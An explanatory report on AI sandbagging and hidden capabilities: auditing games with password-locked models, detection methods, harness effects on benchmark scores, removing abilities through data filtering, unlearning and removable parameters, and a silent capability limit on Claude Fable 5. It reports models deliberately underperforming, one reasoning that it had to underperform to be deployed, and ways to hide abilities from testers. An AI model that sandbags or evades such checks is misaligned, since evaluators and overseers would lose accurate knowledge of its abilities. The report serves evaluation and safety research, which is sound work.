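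Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed models to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might provide dangerous information. The models complied, although they readily gave the right answers under other instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming AI, points out that the instruction came from the researchers. It also describes a study in which researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model did worse and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

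Van der Weij and colleagues also used finetuning to hide specific abilities behind a password. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to recover by using circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins an unwanted answer. Finetuning could still recover the abilities, but steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, failed on the models trained this way.

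### The auditing games

The researchers in these experiments knew there was something to recover, which someone testing a real model does not know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, that simulates this harder problem. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models did so, and on which tests. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every model that sandbagged and no more than 50% to any that did not, and support its accusations with readable evidence.

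The red team made two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. It trained both to imitate a version with 8 billion parameters. Cedar imitated the smaller model on many tasks, unless a string of otherwise unused tokens came first. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The "password" that unlocked its ability was an indent of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the text describing its tools.

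The red team also gave two of the three innocent models odd habits to make them look guilty. It made the third, Yew, by padding the 8-billion-parameter model with layers that do nothing, so that it looked larger.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's suspicion, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
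| Baobab | Innocent; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent; switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent; small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them. It wrongly concluded that all three normal models were sandbagging, and it missed Cedar, which it called the only model fit to deploy. Its one correct verdict, on Oak, was partly luck. The team was 75% confident that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercises, which was true, but 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, which was false. If the team had concluded that no model was sandbagging, it would have been right about three of the five. Its stated confidence may be too high, because the rules gave it a reason to exaggerate.

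Reading transcripts failed because Cedar made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. One question asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar wrote out a numbered list, gave the trombones one line, and answered 8. An AI tool that the blue team used to read transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to 50%.

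The blue team's most instructive mistake was to judge that Yew was sandbagging. Yew was a padded copy of the original 8-billion-parameter model, which the team had as a trusted reference. The team had expected the models under test to be more capable than the reference and became suspicious when Yew wasn't. People who are convinced that a company sells a weakened version of its best model could make the same mistake.

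Prompting misled the team too. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, along with worked examples, and looked for large jumps in score. Many prompts helped innocent models at least as much as sandbagging ones. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. They detected signs of deception in Cedar across many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust the results enough to act on them.

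In phase two, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It took one transcript of a Claude model solving a test question and finetuned the suspect model on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose above those its password unlocked, and the team caught it. The team also dropped its accusation against Maple. But it ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, and training Oak on other tasks did not change its hacking score, so the team wrongly cleared it. The team finished with two correct verdicts out of five and still accused two of the three innocent models.

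After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training Oak on one hacking demonstration would have raised its score by about 35 points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. Training had therefore either taught Oak something new or drawn out ability that the password did not unlock. Models that were not hiding ability also improved with training. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Most models trained on a single game of tic-tac-toe then scored almost 100%, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves.

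Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on the test task before measuring its dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging, because testers can find out what a model can do without knowing why it underperformed. No other method they tried was as reliable. Training the models not to refuse requests gave no improvement, although it had worked in *The Elicitation Game*. Adding random noise to the weights raised scores inconsistently, by an average of 9% when the models were sandbagging and 4% when they were not.

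These results come from one blue team and five models, which is too few to establish a general rate of false accusations. In an easier trial game with five other models, the blue team accused no innocent model and caught one of the two sandbagging models. The red team had made the caught model by training it on the answers of a model told to underperform, and some of its errors were obviously intentional.

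### Detection methods from 2026

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists use to catch patients who fake memory loss. On a four-option exam, someone who knows nothing will get about 25% by guessing. Someone who gets 10 out of 100 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, since a guesser would score that low only about once in 7,000 attempts.

The test failed on small language models told to underperform, because they mostly favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answer. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up, reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. If the right answers are spread evenly across positions, a model that always picks E scores exactly at chance, so the test can't distinguish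 it from a model that doesn't know the answers.

The follow-up proposes using the clustering as a warning sign, because it might appear at any level of accuracy. This could catch a model following a crude instruction, but it would probably miss one like Cedar. The red team had trained Cedar to match the weaker model's probabilities for each possible next token, and so presumably that model's preference for certain positions too.

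*Propensities Please* (2026) describes another approach, in which a model answers the same kind of data-analysis question with and without a warning that high scorers will have their capacity for sabotage removed. A lower score with the warning suggests sandbagging, and the tester doesn't need to know the model's true ability. But this works only if the model does its best without the warning. Oak would have done equally badly in both conditions, unless the tester happened to change the indentation.

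A tester with access to the weights can look for the mechanism behind sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies attention heads, the components of a model that pass information between tokens, and identifies those whose connections changed most when a model sandbagged. Switching those heads off recovered more of the hidden ability and left honest performance almost intact. This is more promising than random noise because it should do little harm to a model that isn't sandbagging. However, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) warns that someone who understands the mechanism could also train a model to resist such interventions.

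The problem is not confined to small models, since OpenAI found in adversarial tests that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected.

### One model, two scores

A tester can also miss much of a model's ability when nobody is hiding it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The weights were not in question here, unlike when OpenAI's o3 scored lower on release than in preview.

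The harnesses differ in what the model retains from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The run with the higher score cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the other.

Extra reasoning did not make up for the weaker harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

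Mixing the two harnesses can exaggerate the gap between models. According to TNW, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Those scores are 92.1 points apart, while the two models' Standard scores are 54.9 points apart.

A better harness does not always bring models closer together. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness for Sol that also kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. If that tripled Sol's 7.8% to about 23%, Astra's lead with similar harnesses would be about 76 points, more than its lead in the Standard harness. This estimate is rough because OpenAI ran its own test and may have used different games.

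Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the company's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If the result holds up, the right software would eliminate Astra's lead on this test. But the company is promoting its own product, and the two scores may not cover the same games.

### What better methods are worth

A gain of 37 points on a set of games is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on an exam. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It measures how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the new method. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the method, and a model without it would need compute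 C′ to reach the same score, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Toolformer, for example, is a small language model that researchers finetuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. It beat GPT-3, a much larger model without tools, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so

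3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 21.

On those tests, the tools improved performance by at least as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The finetuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. But the gain depends heavily on the task. Toolformer didn't improve noticeably at translation, even though it also had a translation tool. The two models came from different families, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

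Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues converted this way were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results and have little confidence in any single figure. When they checked chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step) on newer models, the gains were smaller. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* applies the same measure to improvements in training methods, using a small version of GPT-2, but it does not update the 2023 estimates for tools and prompts. Nobody can simply convert Astra's two scores this way, because that would require knowing how ARC-AGI-3 scores rise with training compute.

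The measure still helps show who can close a gap. Suppose a developer trains an internal model with ten times the compute of its public one. If a customer finds a method that improves performance on some task as much as 20 times the compute would, the customer could get better results from the public model than the developer gets from the internal model without that method. The developer could then apply the same method to the internal model and probably regain its lead, but the customer would already have the ability the developer was withholding.

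### Whether locked models resemble limited ones

The password experiments may not apply to commercial models, because no company sells a password-locked model. The researchers took a model that was good at a task and added a simple rule for when to do it badly. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that real hidden abilities may be less accessible, in which case a few demonstrations would recover less of them. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that underperforms for its own reasons might resist training by doing well on tasks that look like training and continuing to sandbag elsewhere.

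Many restricted releases don't hide abilities in the weights. A smaller model may be less capable, as Yew was, and finetuning can't recover abilities it never had. Fable 5's limits come from its classifiers rather than its weights.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this objection. They worried that an ability hidden by finetuning might be unusually easy to recover, so they trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Those models took two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number. This makes it less likely that the main result depends on a superficial lock, though results from a toy task are weak evidence about a frontier model.

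These experiments test the methods evaluators use to find hidden abilities. If a method fails to find an ability that researchers know is there, it can't be relied on to show that a real model lacks one. This holds whether the model underperformed because of a password, an instruction or a goal of its own. The blue team's failure with transcripts and prompts is therefore a sound reason to distrust a reassuring report based on those methods. Successes carry over less well because real models could be harder to unlock, so although a single demonstration was enough here, it may not be next time.

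### Weak enough to be safe, or far stronger

To claim that a public model is too weak to be dangerous, a developer needs an upper limit on what anyone could get it to do. A low score with an ordinary prompt is poor evidence of such a limit. The claim is more credible if the model still fails after the developer has finetuned it on good demonstrations of the dangerous task and given it a strong harness. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, because after release someone may find a better way to draw out its abilities.

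This approach needs good demonstrations, and perhaps nobody can write them for open-ended work such as original research. An alternative is to reward good results, but that requires someone who can recognise them and a model that sometimes produces them. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model could underperform so consistently that there is nothing to reward.

The claim that an internal model is far stronger also depends on how much the public model can do. A high score for the internal model is good evidence of its abilities, but it doesn't show that the public model lacks them. Better testing methods, such as allowing extra attempts, can shrink or widen the reported gap, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than reported.

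Developers can easily mismeasure the gap without meaning to mislead anyone. They may spend months building a harness for a new model but run the old one with its default settings, which makes the gap look too large. Or they may test an internal model before they have learned how to use it, which makes the gap look too small. A fair comparison would give both models the same demonstrations, tools and budget, then increase the budget and test again. If the public model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the gap's size is still unknown.

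## Experiments on removing an ability from the model itself

Testers would not have to search so hard for a hidden ability if they could be sure the model lacked it. A developer might try to ensure this by removing the ability from the weights. The model would have to stay strong in other fields, and the removal would have to withstand further training, because anyone who can download the weights can train the model on the missing subject.

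Researchers have tried three main approaches: leaving the relevant material out of the training data, training the finished model to unlearn it, and confining the ability to certain parameters and then deleting those. Most of these experiments concern biology or medicine, and they use models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used the topics in WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology.

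A language model compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on these topics. The strong filter then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase, which reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

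A test-taker can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, when guessing should give 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, the training method from *The Elicitation Game*.

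O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology in tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects. But the unfiltered model was weak, since they had trained it only until it got half the WMDP-Bio questions right. Filtering might damage a frontier model in ways that would not show up in one this limited.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing topics for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

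The attack was still small, using about 0.06% as much text as the original training and taking 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing time, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filter failed when the missing facts were in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. A search tool could therefore supply much of the knowledge a filtered model lacks, at least where the information is easy to find. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no defence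 worked when the researchers both supplied the abstract and retrained the model.

This weakness could be useful to a company that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could sell everyone the same filtered model and give only trusted users a database of the missing knowledge.

Filtering whole documents is also crude, because a model can learn from short passages in otherwise unrelated text. GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual medical tokens from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

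The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering also worked better on larger models, which would be encouraging if the trend continued to frontier scale. But the factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned from filtered data. Retraining it directly on medical text takes far less computing than that factor suggests.

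### Training a finished model to forget

With filtering, a developer must decide what to remove before an expensive training run. Unlearning starts with a finished model and two collections of text, one to forget and one to keep. The developer trains the model further to make it worse on the first while trying to preserve its performance on the second. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity toward a random pattern whenever it processes the unwanted subject.

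Removed abilities usually return with retraining. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all of a model's WMDP-Bio performance returned after 200 retraining steps of eight examples each, or 1,600 examples in total. None of the methods it tested prevented this, including the new one it proposed.

A quick recovery could mean that the model had kept the knowledge, or that it had lost the knowledge and learned it again. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes an experiment that separates the two explanations. The researchers made a small Llama model forget a set of facts, until its accuracy on them was 0%. They then retrained it on 10% or 30% of those facts and tested it on the others. The model recovered much of its knowledge of these other facts even though the retraining text did not include them, so it had almost certainly kept that knowledge.

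In most of the models, even harmless retraining brought back unlearned facts. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, describes earlier studies with similar results and concludes that the usual methods suppress knowledge without erasing it. The view that a restriction is a thin layer over the same model is therefore largely right for unlearning.

Unlearning that further training can undo may still be enough if the developer keeps the weights. The Gauss-Newton study points out that a company offering finetuning as a service could reapply the unlearning with little compute after each customer's training. The company couldn't do this for a model that people download and finetune themselves.

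### Confining an ability to parameters that can be deleted

The third approach lets the model learn the subject but controls where it stores that knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea and tested it on virology in a model with 700 million parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia.

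The researchers reserved about 3% of each layer's attention heads and under 2% of its other internal units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only these reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

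This approach handles bad labels better than filtering does. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter would have left all of those tokens in the training data. After the deletion, however, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. The reserved parameters had already specialised in Spanish when the model was trained on the unlabelled stories, so they absorbed most of the learning.

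The Wikipedia model needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. It regained its biology knowledge after 92 million tokens of retraining on the subject, the same number as a strictly filtered model. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 13 million.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added four small modules to an 800-million-parameter model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text from each field always trained that field's module, but only sometimes trained the shared part of the model. Switching off a module removed most of what the model had learned specifically about that field and left its knowledge of the other fields largely intact.

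A company could use this to sell different versions of a model without training each one separately. Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 combinations. Roland and colleagues compared five of these versions with five separately trained, filtered models and found that they performed similarly but took a fifth as much training. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half the training text had no labels, the modular model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered models.

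Much of the 60% score on a removed subject comes from general knowledge of language. The retraining test was mild, at about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether the separation survives the later training that turns a predictor into an assistant. Some subjects may also overlap too much to separate.

### How much retraining each method withstands

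*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that filtering can be much easier to undo than the *Deep Ignorance* result suggests. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data for models with up to about one billion parameters. In the largest model, 100,000 tokens of medical text were enough to undo the filtering.

They also tested a stronger method. Every 50 steps during the original training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the documents the filter had removed. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering. In their smallest model the advantage over filtering was only threefold, so the method seems to work better in larger models.

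| Study | Model and subject | Filtering | Unlearning | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, dual-use biology | Still resistant after 305 million tokens | Circuit breaking was over ten times less resistant | None |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, biology | 85 to 92 million | 13 million | Removable parameters: 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | About 1 billion, medicine | 0.10 million | 0.15 million, on top of filtering | Suppression during training: 2.09 million |

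The results for filtering differ by a factor of more than 3,000, probably partly because the studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted the ability as recovered when the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that required specific knowledge. A model can get better at predicting articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, before it has learned many facts.

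This can't be the whole explanation, because Shilov and colleagues also measured text prediction and needed at least 85 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi gave their attacker the training settings that worked fastest, which may account for some of the difference. The token counts are therefore useful for comparing methods within a study, but a developer couldn't use them to tell how much retraining its own model would withstand.

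Removing a subject also makes a model worse at related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the average penalty on biology exam questions rose by 0.44 with filtering alone and by 0.59 with filtering and suppression. Adding unlearning to filtering instead raised it by 1.13 and gave far less protection.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also attack its own model before releasing the weights. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

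Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. The released model had scored 0% on one test of written answers about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the expert baseline of 20%.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. It generally scored higher than the open-weight models, though often only slightly. On further biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a web browser.

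In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues compared the model only with o3, which did at least as well on every test. Neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints. The extra training brought no clear improvement on professional-level hacking puzzles. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching code in private, but not for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

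According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

Even this result is a lower bound, because Wallace and colleagues used a fairly simple harness and did not return the biology documents they had filtered out to the training data. They also did not retrain the rival open models, so gpt-oss may have added even less to what was already available than the scores suggest.

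The study also included a small test of filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. With refusals trained away, the two models did about equally well in biology. Halving the material on a subject evidently has much less effect than removing nearly all of it.

These comparisons are now more than a year old. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released in July 2025, as High in biology. If the lag held, open-weight models would have reached that level between January and July 2026. This is an extrapolation, but it is enough to make the gpt-oss result a poor guide to the open models released since. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series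 of releases could reach dangerous levels even if each was only slightly better than the last.

### Reducing cyber skills in Claude Opus 4.7

Hacking ability may be harder to remove than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking requires some specialised facts, but also programming skill and persistence. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon. Making a model worse in those respects would also make it a worse programmer. Roland and colleagues removed their model's knowledge of cybersecurity research papers, but did not test whether it could attack a network.

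Anthropic has nevertheless tried to weaken these skills in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. When it released the model in 2026, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. It described those capabilities as less advanced than Mythos Preview's and added safeguards that block high-risk cyber requests. The word "experimented" does not make clear whether the efforts worked.

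In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz summarises Anthropic's own results as showing that Opus 4.7 is ahead of Opus 4.6 in general and about level with it in cyber work. Successfully reducing the model's cyber ability would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary training that happened to improve other skills more. The gap in cyber work between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview doesn't settle the question either, because Opus 4.7 was well behind that model overall. To isolate the effect of its efforts to reduce cyber ability, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without them.

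Anthropic set up its Cyber Verification Program for legitimate security work. Security professionals in the program may be better able than ordinary customers to tell whether a model lacks a skill or their requests are being blocked.

### What an outsider could verify

An outsider with the weights can run the same kind of retraining test. The result is most informative when compared with that of an otherwise identical model that had the ability from the start. O'Brien and colleagues published both filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can repeat their tests.

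Someone without the weights cannot tell whether a developer has deleted a module or only switched it off. A finetuning service would help, but a company could make a suppressed ability appear to be gone by reapplying its unlearning after every finetuning job. Putting the missing facts in the prompt gives one clue, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use such facts, while those with circuit breaking mostly could not. A model that answers well only when the prompt contains the facts is therefore more likely to lack the knowledge than to be blocked from using it.

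| Approach | Cost to general ability | Resistance to retraining | Verifiable with the weights | Verifiable without the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | None observed outside biology in *Deep Ignorance*; neighbouring subjects can suffer | High for specialised facts, but low on Glarou and Jaggi's measure | How much retraining restores the subject, ideally beside an unfiltered twin | Low scores, and whether facts in the prompt raise them |
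| Filtering plus suppression during training | Small in general, larger in neighbouring subjects | About 20 times that of filtering at one billion parameters | The same as for filtering | The same as for filtering |
| Unlearning | Small in general, larger in neighbouring subjects | Low; 200 steps restored nearly everything in one study | Whether retraining on some forgotten facts brings back others | Low scores, but not whether the knowledge remains |
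| Removable parameters | 5% to 6% more computing in Shilov and colleagues' test | About the same as filtering | Whether the parameters are gone, and how much retraining restores the subject | Low scores, but not whether the module is deleted or switched off |

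## Detecting a downgrade that nobody announced

A developer can weaken a model without changing its stored weights by interfering as the model answers some requests, and customers may see no sign of it. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was doing this with Claude Fable 5.

The launch announcement for Fable 5 mentioned no new safeguards except the classifiers that cause a visible fallback. A passage in the 319-page system card described another safeguard. When a request concerned the development of frontier language models, Fable 5 would give a less effective answer, and Anthropic would not tell the user. Willison (2026) believed this was the first silent intervention of this kind that Anthropic had announced.

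### Fable 5's hidden limit

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, reprints the passage in full. Anthropic gave three examples of methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see. Steering vectors push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which the operator can apply to only some requests. Anthropic did not say which of these it used.

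It did specify that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Fable 5 would silently default to a less capable one. The difference matters for detection because a test for a substitute model would not have found one.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It listed pretraining pipelines, systems for training a model across many machines, and AI chip design as examples of the targeted work.

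Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, but it worried most about customers willing to break them. It explained the secrecy only after the launch, in a statement that Willison reprinted. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

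The essay suggests a further reason for secrecy. Some automated jailbreaks try many versions of a prompt and build on those that the classifier doesn't flag. A slightly worse answer reveals much less than a refusal about whether a prompt was flagged, but it also makes the downgrade harder for honest testers to detect.

Critics attacked both the limit and the secrecy. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in this way. Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai, a research group, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

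The most serious problem is that the limit could have interfered with outside research and testing. Much safety research resembles frontier development, and the essay reports that almost nobody in its author's circle could tell whether their own work would trigger the limit. Outside evaluators would have been in the same position. To measure how well Fable 5 can automate AI research, they have to give it the kind of task that Anthropic was targeting. The score could then come out too low, and they would underestimate how dangerous the model is.

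Anthropic announced the reversal on 10 June, a day after the release, and amended the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives. It kept the limit itself. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the limit also served national security by stopping foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

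A reader commenting on the essay reported that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 while the reader was using it to check the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader said the work was good and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

### Why random sampling would miss it

People learned of the hidden limit from the system card and not from tests. Suppose a tester had sent Fable 5 random requests, each with a 0.03% chance of triggering the limit. The chance that at least one of n requests would trigger it is

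1 − (1 − 0.0003)^n,

which reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. By then the tester would have received about three weakened answers on average, with nothing to mark them.

Average scores would not have revealed the limit either. If Fable 5 normally succeeded on 80% of requests and failed every request the limit affected, its overall success rate would fall by 0.024 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small would take about 44 million requests to each version.

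A tester in the affected field would have met the limit much sooner. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would apply to 30% of their requests. Nine requests would then be enough for a 95% chance of triggering it. AI companies probably send more traffic than most customers, so the limit may apply to a smaller share of their requests. According to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*, the research firm SemiAnalysis complained almost immediately that filters were affecting its work on graphics processors. SemiAnalysis may have triggered one of the visible classifiers, since the hidden limit gave no notice.

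Recognising a weakened answer is harder than triggering one. A poor answer about a pretraining pipeline may be due to the limit or to the difficulty of the question. To tell which, a tester needs the same model without the limit. If the limit cut the success rate in this field from 80% to 60%, about 80 tasks on each version would usually be enough to detect the drop. But customers had no unrestricted Fable 5 to compare with.

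Someone without access to the unrestricted version could test for a downgrade by disguising the task. A problem about dividing a training run among thousands of processors could become one about dividing a weather simulation. A much better answer to the disguised version would suggest a downgrade. The test would not be conclusive, because the rewording might make the problem easier, and a good classifier might recognise the task anyway.

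Readers of the essay disagreed about whether a determined opponent could detect a weakened answer without a full-strength one for comparison. One thought Chinese developers would need only a few hours to learn the pattern and would then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubted that people who had never seen the full-strength answers could spot the weakened ones so easily. The second reader is probably right about a subtle limit, though a crude one might be noticeable without a comparison. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model, but it found no increase in those signs in the version it launched.

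A hidden limit could also target far fewer people. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company could apply one to members of a political party, or to a single person, and withdraw it quickly. Tests run from other people's accounts would not detect it, regardless of the number of requests.

### How many tasks it takes to notice a decline

Customers more often suspect that a model they use every day has become worse at everything. The obvious check is to run many tasks on the old and new versions and compare the success rates. The rates will differ a little by chance, so the tester has to decide how much error to accept.

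Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. They also usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a decline of the size they are looking for. If the success rate falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of tasks needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

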